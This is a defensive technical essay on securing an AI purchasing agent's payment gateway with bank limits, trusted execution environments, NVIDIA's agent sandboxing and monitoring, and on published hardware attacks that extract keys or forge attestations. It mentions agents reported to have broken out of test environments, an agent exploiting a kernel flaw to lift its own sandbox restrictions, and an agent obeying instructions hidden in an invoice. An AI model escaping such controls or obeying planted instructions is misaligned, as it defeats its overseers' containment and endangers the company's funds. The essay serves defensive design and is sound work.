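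McCune and colleagues tried this with a certificate authority, which signs certificates stating who owns which key. They acknowledged that malicious software on the server could still submit bad requests, but the isolated code could apply rules and keep a log. The authority could later revoke bad certificates without replacing its own key. A payment is harder to undo because the bank may not be able to recover the money.

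The attacker also keeps control of everything outside the isolated code. A false invoice for 4,800 euros from a listed supplier would pass, and so would ten of them unless the code tracks earlier payments. The code would have to store its running total on a disk that the attacker controls, and the attacker could replace today's total with yesterday's. The code could detect the replacement by including a TPM counter's value in each record and incrementing the counter with every payment.

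Flicker's great advantage is that an application has to trust very little of its code, as few as 250 lines, compared with almost 50,000 for Xen, a widely used hypervisor. A payment gateway would need about 3,500 lines for Flicker's core, TPM software and cryptographic library, not counting the payment policy. A specialist could still review that much code thoroughly.

Speed is a smaller problem. Launching a full 64-kilobyte block took about 178 milliseconds on the test machine, and a TPM quote took almost a second. The rest of the machine stops during each session, but that pause would be tolerable for a few hundred supplier payments a day.

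The bigger obstacle is that Flicker remained a research system. The release notes for version 0.7 list only 32-bit Linux and Windows 7 as supported systems, and list the older TPM 1.2 as a requirement. Intel and AMD intended dynamic launch mainly for starting a whole hypervisor or secure kernel. This use removes the firmware and bootloader from the trusted computing base, but an attacker who later takes over the launched kernel has the same power as they would without dynamic launch. Newer processors can keep a program isolated while the operating system continues to run, which is more practical than pausing the operating system for every signature.

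### Short-lived credentials and regular restarts

The bank could require the payment key to come with a certificate that the verifier renews every hour after a successful quote. This does little against an undiscovered takeover, because the quote still matches and the attacker gets a new certificate each time.

It helps more once somebody knows about the problem. If the company disconnects the gateway, its authority ends within an hour, even if nobody contacts the bank. If a researcher publishes a kernel flaw, the verifier can remove that kernel from its list, and every gateway still running it loses its authority within the hour. However, a broken verifier also stops all payments.

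Regular restarts limit how long malware can stay in memory. The company could cut the gateway's power briefly every night, and the bank could require the restart count in the quote to rise each day. An attacker who got in through a rare opportunity, such as an administrator's mistake, would lose control by the next morning. But an attacker with a program still on the machine could quickly regain control. *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* (Whittaker, 2026) describes an exploit that took about five seconds and succeeded 97% of the time. Nightly restarts are therefore most useful when combined with prompt updates, which also need a restart to take effect.

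### Limits at the bank

The most dependable remedy is for the bank to limit what the key can pay, because the attacker doesn't control the bank's computers. Suppose the bank allows the key to pay at most 20,000 euros a day. If the company takes three days to notice the attack, it loses at most 60,000 euros, instead of millions in an hour. The company can choose the daily limit based on how much it can afford to lose before somebody checks the accounts.

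A list of approved payees enforced by the bank is stricter still. The payment to the attacker's own account would fail, and the attacker could only send money to the company's existing suppliers. The company could probably recover most of that money, unless the attacker was working with one of the suppliers.

These limits work only if the gateway can't change them. If the payment key can also add a payee or raise the daily cap, the attacker will do that first. The bank should require a different key for such changes, preferably one on a separate device that a person controls. The company then has to accept some delay when it takes on a new supplier or receives an unusually large bill.

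## Does isolating the gateway from the operating system help?

Isolation helps a great deal against an attacker who controls the kernel, because they can no longer read the signing key or alter the policy check. A trusted execution environment (TEE) places the gateway's program, policy and key in memory that the processor prevents the rest of the machine from accessing. But the attacker still controls the disk, network connection and power, and can exploit any flaw in the isolated software.

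### How SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine

SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, isolates a whole virtual machine, known as the *guest*. The company would run the gateway in a guest with its own operating system. The hypervisor starts guests and divides the machine's resources among them. On most Linux servers it is part of the host's kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel also controls the hypervisor. Normally this attacker could read and change everything in the guest. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* how the processor protects a guest from a hostile hypervisor.

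The first protection is encryption. A separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates a random key for each guest and never exposes it to software on the main processor. The chip encrypts the guest's data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. It also encrypts the guest's registers, which hold the values in use, whenever the hypervisor takes over. An attacker who copies the memory containing the payment key gets only ciphertext.

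Encryption alone would not protect the supplier list. The hypervisor decides which physical page of memory, a block of 4 kilobytes, each guest address refers to. Suppose the finance manager removes a supplier at 11:00. Under AMD's earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, an attacker could have saved the encrypted page at 09:00 and put it back after the change. The page would have decrypted correctly, and the gateway would have kept approving payments to the removed supplier.

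SEV-SNP adds a table that records, for every physical page, which guest owns it, at which address it belongs and whether the guest has accepted it. If the attacker tries to swap the page, the following happens:

1. The guest has already accepted the page with the current supplier list at address A.
2. The hypervisor assigns a different page to address A. The hardware always marks a newly assigned page as not yet accepted.
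3. The gateway reads address A. The processor finds the mark and raises an exception instead of returning data.
4. The guest's kernel knows that it had already accepted a page at this address, so it concludes that the hypervisor has interfered, and stops.

The last step depends on the guest's software, which must refuse to accept a second page at the same address. Otherwise, the attacker could switch between the two pages at will. The attacker can't overwrite the original page, because the processor blocks the hypervisor's writes to the guest's private pages.

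### Releasing the key only to the right software

The isolation would be worthless if the attacker had supplied the isolated software. The Secure Processor therefore measures the guest as the hypervisor loads it, page by page:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest || hash of page || address || page type || permissions)

The final value, the *launch digest*, works much like a PCR. In a typical set-up it covers the guest's firmware, kernel, initial files and start-up options, but nothing that the guest later reads from disk. If the gateway program is on the disk, the company can put a hash of the disk image in the start-up options and have the guest's kernel check every block against it.

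The company can't put the payment key in the image, because the host has the image before the chip encrypts it. Instead, the gateway starts without a key and gets it from a key service that the company runs on another machine:

1. The gateway creates a temporary key pair inside the guest and asks the key service for a nonce.
2. It requests an *attestation report* from the Secure Processor, and supplies a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key. The report has room for 64 bytes of such data.
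3. The Secure Processor signs a report containing this hash, the launch digest and the versions of the chip's firmware. Its signing key comes from secrets that AMD built into the chip.
4. The key service checks the signature against AMD's certificates. It confirms that the launch digest is on its list, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging, which could expose the guest's memory, is off.
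5. It checks the hash, encrypts the payment key with the temporary public key and sends it to the gateway. Only that guest can decrypt it.

If the attacker starts a gateway without the 5,000-euro cap, the launch digest is different and the key service does not release the key at step 4. Ganesan applies the same rule to agents in the cloud, so that someone who tampers with an agent's software image doesn't receive its keys.

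As with a TPM's reference values, somebody must remove old versions from the list promptly. The company must also be able to calculate the expected digest from its own build. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside one program is enough to change the digest.

The company wouldn't need the key service if the gateway created the payment key itself. The report would include a hash of the public half, and the bank would check the report before registering the key. But the key would be lost when the guest stopped, so the bank would have to register a new one after every restart.

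### Intel TDX and AWS Nitro Enclaves

Intel's TDX also isolates whole virtual machines, and Asad and colleagues write that such designs differ from AMD's mostly in names and firmware details. Unlike AMD's design, TDX places a software module signed by Intel between the hypervisor and the guest. The guest can also extend some of TDX's registers after launch, so it can record the gateway program's hash when it loads the program.

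AWS Nitro Enclaves move some of the memory and processor cores of a virtual server rented from Amazon into a second virtual machine, the enclave. The enclave has no disk, no network connection and no way to log in, and it can communicate only with the server it came from. Amazon's key management service can check the enclave's measurements before releasing a key.

An attacker who takes over the kernel of the rented server can't get into the enclave. But the company has to trust Amazon's hypervisor, which enforces this separation. SEV-SNP and TDX are meant to keep out the cloud provider's hypervisor too. This difference may not matter much to a company that mainly fears a break-in on its own server.

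### The payment on a hostile host

Suppose the gateway runs in an SEV-SNP guest, and the purchasing agent runs on the same host, outside the guest. The attacker has complete control of the host from the start.

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the payment key from memory | The attacker gets ciphertext |
| Raise the 5,000-euro cap in the gateway's memory | The processor blocks the change |
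| Start a gateway that has no cap | The key service withholds the key |
| Change the payee in an order that the gateway has signed | The bank rejects the signature |
| Ask the gateway to pay the attacker's account | The gateway refuses, because the account is not on the list |
| Ask the gateway to pay a listed supplier 4,800 euros for a false invoice | The gateway signs |
| Discard the signed order or hold it back | The supplier gets no money, or gets it late |
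| Restore yesterday's disk | The gateway may use an old supplier list or forget today's payments |
| Send a request that exploits a flaw in the gateway | The attacker may take over the gateway and copy the key |

With a TPM on an ordinary host, the same attacker could get an order signed for any amount and any account. Isolating the gateway limits the attacker to signatures for payments that the policy allows, so gaps in the policy, such as a missing rule against paying the same invoice twice, matter more.

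No TEE can force the host to deliver a message. The attacker can switch off the guest, or hold back a signed order until it expires at 14:05. A second gateway on another host would keep payments going. The host may also control the guest's clock, and a false time could lead the gateway to sign an order that expires next week. Newer AMD chips can give the guest a clock that the hypervisor can't alter, and the bank can reject any expiry time that is too far ahead.

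### Restoring old storage

SEV-SNP stops the attacker from restoring old pages in memory, but it doesn't protect the disk. Suppose the gateway enforces a limit of 20,000 euros a day and stores the running total on disk. After four payments of 4,800 euros the total is 19,200, and the gateway refuses a fifth. The attacker stops the guest, restores a copy of the disk made that morning before the first payment, and starts the guest again. The launch digest is still correct, so the key service releases the key. The gateway reads a total of zero and signs four more payments.

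Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because this morning's copy was encrypted with the right key. The manager's signature on an old supplier list also remains valid. Even without an old disk, the attacker could start two copies of the guest. Both have the correct digest, so both can get the payment key, and each keeps its own total.

The gateway therefore needs a record that the host can't rewind. It could report each payment to the key service before signing, and the key service could refuse to release the key to a second copy while the first is active, but payments would stop if the key service went down. A hardware TPM's counter would also work, as in Flicker. A daily limit at the bank avoids the problem, because the bank has its own record of every payment.

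### The kernel inside the guest

A guest needs its own kernel, and if that kernel is ordinary Linux, it may have the same kinds of flaws that let the attacker into the host. The hypervisor also has many opportunities to exploit those flaws, because it supplies the guest's network traffic, disk contents and device responses. Asad and colleagues advise the guest to copy every response out of shared memory before using it, and to check it where possible, though often there is nothing to check a device's response against.

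Attestation wouldn't reveal such an attack, because the launch digest, like a PCR, doesn't change when someone later tampers with memory.

In one respect, a takeover of the guest is worse than a takeover of a host with a TPM. The payment key is in the guest's memory, so the attacker can copy it and keep signing orders on another computer. The company can avoid this by keeping the key in an HSM that accepts requests only from a guest with the right launch digest. An attacker in the guest could then misuse the key, but only until the company cut the connection.

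SEV-SNP can also divide the guest into four privilege levels. A small program can run at a higher level than the guest's kernel, which then cannot read or change the program's memory. AMD's usual candidate for the top level is the *Secure VM Service Module*, which can provide a virtual TPM. But if only the virtual TPM is at the top level, an attacker who controls the guest's kernel can ask it to sign any order, as with a hardware TPM. To prevent this, the company would have to put the policy check at the top level too.

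A policy check on its own can be small enough for someone to review properly. Whoever adds a launch digest to the approved list vouches for all the software it covers. With a full Linux guest, that includes the kernel and many libraries, and every security update changes the digest. A program as small as the Flicker version of the gateway would rarely need an update.

But such a small program can't do very much. It could compare an account number with a signed list, but reading a PDF invoice would take far more code. Software outside the protected program would have to extract the amount and payee, and an attacker who controlled that software could change them.

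### A separate machine

The company can also put the gateway on a different machine from the agent, as aiAuthZ does, which requires no special processor. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can then send requests to the gateway but can't read or change its memory. The separation also deals with a weakness that SEV-SNP only reduces, which is that a host sharing a processor with the gateway can observe the timing of its work and which memory pages it uses, and sometimes infer secrets from them.

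A TEE on the separate machine would also limit an attacker who broke into that machine's kernel. A company could reasonably use both, although the separate machine's I/O and remote administration still need protection.

NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* instead suggests moving agents off employees' own devices and into managed virtual machines. These block outgoing connections by default, and a person has to approve any action that changes something. The purchasing agent would then no longer share a machine with the finance manager's email and saved passwords.

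### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

A server can also have a second processor that checks the agent's traffic. NVIDIA (2026) announced such a design, the Open Agent Safety Platform, on 28 September, after several AI laboratories reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. It consists of the open-source software OpenShell and Sentry, which runs on separate hardware. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the hardware monitoring as optional.

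OpenShell runs each agent in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and network services the agent can use. The component NVIDIA calls the gateway manages the sandboxes and distributes policies, while a separate component, the supervisor, allows or refuses each request. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can let an agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same interface. For example, the purchasing agent could look up invoices in the accounting system but not edit the supplier list. The agent never has the real passwords and keys, because the supervisor inserts them after its checks.

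OpenShell also includes a *policy prover*, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy stays within limits that the company has set. If the policy doesn't, the prover can give an example of an action that exceeds those limits. The check could reveal that a new rule lets the agent add its own payees, but not if the company had forgotten to set a limit on payees.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about where the supervisor runs. *How OpenShell Works* places it inside every sandbox, where it starts the agent as a restricted process. An October post by NVIDIA (2026) describes it as "completely separate to the sandbox". The difference matters because an agent that broke out of its restrictions could more easily reach a supervisor in the same environment.

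Either way, the software depends on a kernel. NVIDIA says the sandbox's protections include Landlock, seccomp and network namespaces, which the Linux kernel enforces. If the sandbox is an ordinary container, it shares the host's kernel, and an agent that exploited a flaw in that kernel could remove its own restrictions. A separate NVIDIA design runs containers in small virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP or TDX, and there NVIDIA explicitly treats the host's kernel as untrusted.

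Sentry is meant to keep working after the host has failed. It runs on BlueField-4, a network processor with its own software, which NVIDIA builds into every computing and storage unit of its Vera Rubin systems. An attacker who controls only the host's kernel should therefore not be able to turn Sentry off. According to NVIDIA (2026), one part of Sentry decrypts the agent's traffic and checks requests against a policy, and another inspects the memory of the environment where the agent runs. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain a threat within milliseconds.

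If every connection to the bank goes through BlueField-4, Sentry could refuse a false payment order to an unlisted account even when the host is compromised. But NVIDIA puts most emphasis on controlling the only path between the agent and its language model, and an attacker who controls the host doesn't need the model to send a payment order. The company making the payments would have to route the bank connection through the same processor and have someone write rules for payments. Checking the order before it leaves matters more than speed, because the bank may act on a single order.

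The memory inspection could also conflict with a TEE. SEV-SNP normally blocks devices from reading a guest's private memory, so a network processor couldn't inspect a gateway inside such a guest unless the guest agreed to trust it. A sensible arrangement would let the network processor inspect the agent, which the company doesn't trust anyway, but not the gateway.

### Can one number rank these protections?

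The four assurance levels that Ganesan proposed in November 2026 rank these arrangements as follows:

| Level | Protection | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The keys are in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, and the hardware measures the program that runs the agent | SEV-SNP, TDX, Nitro Enclaves, Arm CCA |
| 2 | The keys are in dedicated hardware, but nothing isolates the software on the host | TPM, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
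| 1 | The keys are in a keystore without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud identity | An operating system's keystore |
| 0 | The keys are in software | A key file |

A verifier works out the level from the hardware's signed evidence. This also gives the company some privacy, because detailed evidence could let different services recognise the same machine.

Ranking a TPM on an ordinary host below a TEE makes sense if the main threat is an attacker who controls the kernel and wants to change what the gateway signs. Other attacks can reverse the order. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the gateway program, a key in a TPM stays in the TPM, while a key in a TEE's memory may leak. Manufacturers also build secure elements to resist tampering, while AMD doesn't design SEV-SNP to withstand invasive physical attacks. A gateway on its own well-protected machine with an HSM would probably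 get level 2, although it might be safer than a level 3 system with a badly maintained guest.

Level 3 also covers systems that differ in important ways. Nitro Enclaves require trust in Amazon's hypervisor, but SEV-SNP doesn't require trust in the cloud provider's. Isolating the agent's code protects the agent from the host, but doesn't necessarily protect the key from the agent. If the agent and the key are in the same guest, an agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice is already inside the protected area. Ganesan's cloud design puts the key holder in either a companion process or a separate enclave service, and Level 3 covers both.

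The levels are still useful as a minimum requirement. A bank could use them to reject gateways that keep their keys in files. For larger payments, it should ask separately whether the key can leave the hardware and who could change the policy check without changing the attestation evidence.

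## How has the hardware itself been broken?

All these protections assume the chip works as its maker describes, but researchers have repeatedly found chips that don't. They have extracted private keys from TPMs, secure elements and TEEs, in some cases with equipment that cost far less than the 4,800 euros the agent wants to pay. Attacks that extract an attestation key are the most damaging, because the attacker can then pass off an ordinary computer as protected hardware.

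### TPMs and secure elements

In 2017 a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's chips created RSA keys. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can find the two large prime numbers behind it. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key, without access to the chip. Breaking a 2,048-bit key took at most about 100 years of processor time, which could be split across rented machines for roughly $40,000. The flaw affected TPMs, security keys and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Infineon corrected its software, but owners still had to replace every weak key. Key attestation would not have warned the bank, because it certifies that a key has never left the chip, and that would still have been true.

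Several later attacks exploit a weakness of ECDSA, a common signature method. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number *k* and consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. If *h* is the hash of the message and *d* is the private key, then in modular arithmetic:

s = (h + r × d) / k

The bank knows *r*, *s* and *h*. Anyone who also learns *k* can solve for the private key:

d = (s × k − h) / r

TPM-FAIL, published in 2019, showed that Intel's firmware TPM and a certified STMicroelectronics chip signed slightly faster when *k* was small, which let the researchers work out *d* by timing many signatures. On the Intel TPM, this took minutes for an attacker on the same machine and about five hours over a network in one test. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, stresses that the attack needs no physical access. It therefore removed the TPM's main advantage, that an attacker who controls the kernel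 can use the payment key but not extract it. Both manufacturers fixed the flaw.

EUCLEAK (2024) measured the electromagnetic signals that Infineon chips gave off while dividing by *k*. The attacker had to open the device, measure it for a few minutes and use about $11,000 worth of equipment. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through around 80 security certifications. Yubico, whose YubiKey 5 security keys contained the chip, switched to different software for new keys, but nobody can update the firmware on keys already sold.

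Other attacks target the motherboard wires that connect a separate TPM chip to the processor. In 2024, a security researcher known as stacksmashing used a circuit board costing under 10 dollars to read a laptop's disk-encryption key from those wires in 43 seconds. The company's payment key never travels over them, but a sealed secret or the gateway's password may. An attacker who resets the TPM without restarting the processor can also send it the approved measurements, so that the register reaches b952 while the machine runs other software. TPMs can encrypt messages on these wires, and recent Linux kernels support this, but the measurements at the start of the boot usually still travel unprotected.

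A firmware TPM has no such wires, but in 2023 the faulTPM attack extracted the secrets of AMD's version. It briefly disturbed the processor's voltage, which made the processor skip a signature check and run the attackers' code. The attack required two to three hours with the machine and about $200 of equipment. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that similar techniques had already worked against the security processor behind SEV-SNP. The code that can be made to skip the check is permanently in the chip, so an update can't fully remove the weakness.

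### Why encrypted memory leaks

Server TEEs encrypt memory without adding randomness, so under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose one location in the gateway's memory records whether a supplier is approved, and "yes" always appears there as 7c20 and "no" as e19b. An attacker who can see the ciphertext but can't decrypt it can still tell when the answer changes. If they learn the answer once, they can recognise it afterwards.

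Intel's earlier SGX, a TEE that protects individual programs, avoided this on ordinary PCs by varying the encryption with every write. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *Poster*, Intel gave up this protection when it raised the memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as a general trend of makers accepting less resistance to physical attacks in return for speed.

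To exploit the repetition, researchers place an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot. Chuang and colleagues used theirs to find the *k* in a signature. The signing software first stores a table of precomputed values, and the interposer records the encrypted form of each. The software then splits *k* into short pieces and uses each piece to choose which value to read from the table. By matching these encrypted reads to the recorded values, the researchers recovered the pieces of *k*, and then the private key, from a single signature.

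The TEE.fail attack works on servers with DDR5, the current type of memory. The researchers built equipment to monitor a memory module for under 1,000 dollars, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around 170,000 dollars. They also needed control of the operating system to steer the relevant data to the module they were monitoring.

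The earlier WireTap attack used an interposer in the same price range against SGX on servers with older DDR4 memory (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). It extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*).

Battering RAM can tamper with memory traffic as well as listen to it. KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, says its interposer costs less than 50 euros. The board behaves normally while the server starts and then, as The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers, "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations". SEV-SNP's table of who owns each page can't prevent this, because the redirection happens after the data has left the processor. An attacker could use it to replace the current supplier list with this morning's, which the table was supposed to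 stop.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Products | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | The server's memory slots and its operating system | Under 1,000 dollars | SGX with DDR4 | The machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief access to the motherboard, then control of the host | Under 50 euros | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | The ability to replay or corrupt protected memory; on SGX, also to read it |
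| TEE.fail (2025) | The server's memory slots and its operating system | Under 1,000 dollars | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Attestation keys on Intel, signing keys on AMD |
| Milan root seed (2026) | Control of the host and its firmware storage, with no physical access | None | SEV-SNP on AMD EPYC 7003 | The secret behind the chip's attestation keys |

### What TEE.fail made possible

On Intel servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine fully up to date. They could then sign a report stating that any software they chose was running under TDX protection, while running it with no protection. They demonstrated this against BuilderNet, a service that handles millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum blockchain. A machine's operator could steal its secrets and profit from advance knowledge of transactions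 without anyone noticing.

The forged reports also undermined NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which extends the protection to graphics processors running AI models. A customer checks one attestation for the virtual machine and another for the graphics processor. The researchers forged the virtual machine's attestation and used a graphics processor attestation from a different computer, and both passed the customer's checks. The customer would have believed that a language model was handling their data in protected hardware, while the operator could read everything.

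TEE.fail extracted an ECDSA signing key directly from a protected guest on AMD's newest server processors (The Hacker News, 2025). The guest signed with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose signing code takes the same time whatever the key. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, was also on, but neither protection stopped the attack. A gateway that signs payment orders inside such a guest could have its payment key stolen the same way. The Hacker News reports no evidence that criminals have used TEE.fail, and says software countermeasures exist but are likely to be expensive.

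### The makers' position

AMD and Intel both consider these attacks outside the scope of their protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects the company's 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but Intel still excludes physical attacks. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The only partial remedy is for Battering RAM. Intel (2025) says that an integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against redirected addresses.

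Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." If customers need a TEE because they don't trust whoever runs the server, it makes little sense to exclude attacks by people who can open the server. AMD and Intel did state this limit in advance, in 2020 and 2021 respectively, so they haven't broken a promise. But a bank that checks an attestation report remotely can't tell from it who has physical access to the server, or whether the server is in a guarded data centre or a garage.

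The exclusion also affects how companies learn about these attacks. Sardar (2026) lists no CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for either WireTap or TEE.fail. Many companies decide what to fix by scanning for CVEs, and such a scan would not report a server vulnerable to TEE.fail.

AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack on its security processor but still offers firmware updates for four series of EPYC processors. AMD probably fixed this problem because firmware, unlike a memory encryption engine, is easy to replace.

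### The root seed on EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin's own attack doesn't require physical access. It targets Milan (the EPYC 7003 series), the first EPYC generation with SEV-SNP, and extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

AMD designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger new firmware. Each chip has a random *root seed*, stored in tiny fuses that the factory sets. The chip hashes this seed repeatedly, and the number of hashes depends on the firmware's version *v*:

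seed for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root seed

Firmware version 4 gets a seed produced by 251 hashes, and version 3 gets one produced by 252. An attacker who breaks into version 3 would have to reverse a hash to obtain version 4's seed, which is infeasible. The chip repeats the procedure for three layers of firmware and derives its attestation key from the final result. The key service can therefore conclude that a report with a valid signature for version 4 was produced by version 4.

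This reasoning fails if someone obtains the root seed, because all the other seeds are derived from it. Shen and Qin first used a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code to run their own program on the security processor with old firmware, an attack they call MilanLaunchy. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses against reading but not further writing, and exploited this in two ways to recover the seed. An attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which server owners can often do remotely. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this level of access.

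With the seed, the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released, so updating the firmware doesn't help.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021, and says it is impossible on firmware version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 or later. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied in April 2026 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on the first step.

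I think AMD's reply misses the problem. Recent firmware blocks MilanLaunchy, but an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware, extract the seed and forge a report that names the recent version. AMD's versioned keys were meant to prevent this kind of rollback attack. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and suggest write-protecting the fuses in future chips. A bank could reasonably refuse all attestations from the EPYC 7003 series for payments.

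AMD has handled other flaws better. When researchers found that its processors would load malicious *microcode*, the low-level instructions inside the processor, AMD issued an update and made the attestation report show whether a machine had it. A verifier could then reject unpatched machines. This works as long as the key that signs the report stays secret.

### When an imitation passes every check

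Suppose an attacker buys a second-hand server with the same type of processor as the company's gateway and extracts its attestation key.

1. On a laptop, the attacker asks the company's key service for a nonce and creates a temporary key pair.
2. The attacker writes a report containing the launch digest of the approved gateway, the latest firmware version and a hash of the nonce and temporary public key, and signs it with the stolen attestation key.
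3. The key service checks the signature against the maker's certificates. Everything matches, so it encrypts the payment key with the temporary public key and sends it.
4. The attacker decrypts the payment key and signs an order for 48,000 euros.

The attacker never touched the company's gateway. This attack may involve no protected hardware by the time the laptop sends its report, whereas the cuckoo attack needs a real TPM running approved software somewhere.

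If one gateway is compromised, the bank can delete its key. A leaked attestation key endangers every service that accepts any genuine chip of that kind, including services that have never dealt with the machine it came from. These services cannot distinguish an imitation using the leaked key from a genuine chip. They can reject the whole processor model, but that also excludes all the uncompromised machines that use it.

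An attack can do even more damage when many machines share one secret. Chuang and colleagues took a key from a single node of Secret, a blockchain network worth 57 million dollars at the time, and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's confidential data.

### Checking where the machine is

Most of these attacks need someone to open a server, so several groups want attestation to show who looks after the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the TEE's report with a quote from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The verifier compares the measurements in both to confirm that they describe the same virtual machine on the same computer. An attacker with a forged TDX report would also need a matching quote from a TPM in the provider's data centre.

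The system was built on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which measures a guest only at launch and so provides too little to compare. Sakurai, who proposes a rival design, cites a time of about 550 milliseconds for each quote from a physical TPM and objects that the TPM adds weaknesses of its own, such as TPM-FAIL.

The design also assumes that the cloud provider is honest. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is plausible for the provider as a business, but less convincing for a single technician who could attack the servers with a 50-euro circuit board.

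The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with a similar name, keeps a public register of which chips are in which locations. Its members may visit a site to confirm an entry, and a majority must approve each addition. Secret Labs, which develops the Secret network and promotes the register, said after TEE.fail that no data or funds were at risk because nobody could realistically get physical access to its cloud machines. The company has an obvious interest in making this claim about its own suppliers.

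TEE Anchor is simpler. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate containing this identifier, and the verifier checks that the two identifiers match. A key stolen from another server fails this check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. TEE Anchor works with Intel's and AMD's TEEs and, in an emulator, with Arm's.

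Intel has proposed a similar signed statement of ownership, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines only for SGX and TDX. AMD offers cloud providers their own attestation keys, but apparently does not offer them to other organisations.

In practice, a company with one or two gateways can give the bank and the key service a list of its processors' identifiers. The attacker's second-hand server would then fail at step 3. The list doesn't help if someone attacks the company's own server, because the forged reports would carry an identifier on the list. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, but on an EPYC 7003 server a kernel attacker could extract the root seed by software alone.

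### Revocation and a second maker

A company that learns an attestation key has leaked has to get that chip rejected quickly. Sakurai points out that revocation through the maker can be slow, and lets the organisation withdraw its own certificate instead. Makers usually respond by withdrawing the old firmware version, but that doesn't stop someone who has a Milan root seed, so the verifier has to reject the chip itself.

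Someone first has to notice the theft, though. An interposer that only records memory traffic may leave no trace once the attacker removes it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's user forum, Elod raises the possibility that someone extracted a processor's key months before the buyer installed the processor. Elod asked Intel how an owner could restore trust in such a processor and got no public answer. A company that buys servers for payments should therefore avoid second-hand ones.

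The bank could also require two signatures on each order, one from a gateway on AMD hardware and one from a gateway on Intel hardware, with each gateway checking the policy separately. This would have stopped an attacker who had only a Milan root seed. It would do less against an interposer, because Battering RAM and TEE.fail each worked on both AMD and Intel products, which share a weakness in memory encryption. The same technician can also open both gateways if they are in the same room.

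A better pair would fail in different ways. For example, the gateway could run in a TEE while its payment key stays in an HSM that erases its keys if someone opens the device. An attacker with a forged attestation could then misuse the key but not copy it.

### Certificates and ageing algorithms

Someone with the maker's secret keys could forge attestations even if the chips themselves had no flaws. Asad and colleagues describe how AMD certifies its chips. A root key, which AMD keeps in HSMs, certifies one key for each processor family, and that key certifies the individual chips. Anyone who stole a family key could certify an attestation key created on a laptop, without extracting anything from a chip. Sakurai adds that the maker knows either the chips' attestation keys or the secrets used to derive them. The bank therefore relies on AMD or Intel to guard this information, and to resist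 any employee or government that wants a false certificate. A list of known processors limits the damage from certificates for chips that don't exist, but not from a copy of a listed chip's key.

The signature algorithms may also become insecure while the hardware is still in use. TPMs today mostly sign their quotes with RSA or elliptic-curve algorithms such as ECDSA, and AMD's chips sign their attestation reports with ECDSA. A sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private keys from the public ones. In 2024 NIST published standards for signatures meant to withstand this, including ML-DSA. The Trusted Computing Group has since added ML-DSA to the TPM specification, but that doesn't add it to chips already on motherboards. Since 2022 Infineon has sold a TPM that checks a quantum-resistant signature on its own firmware updates, which makes later updates safer but doesn't make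 its quotes quantum-resistant.

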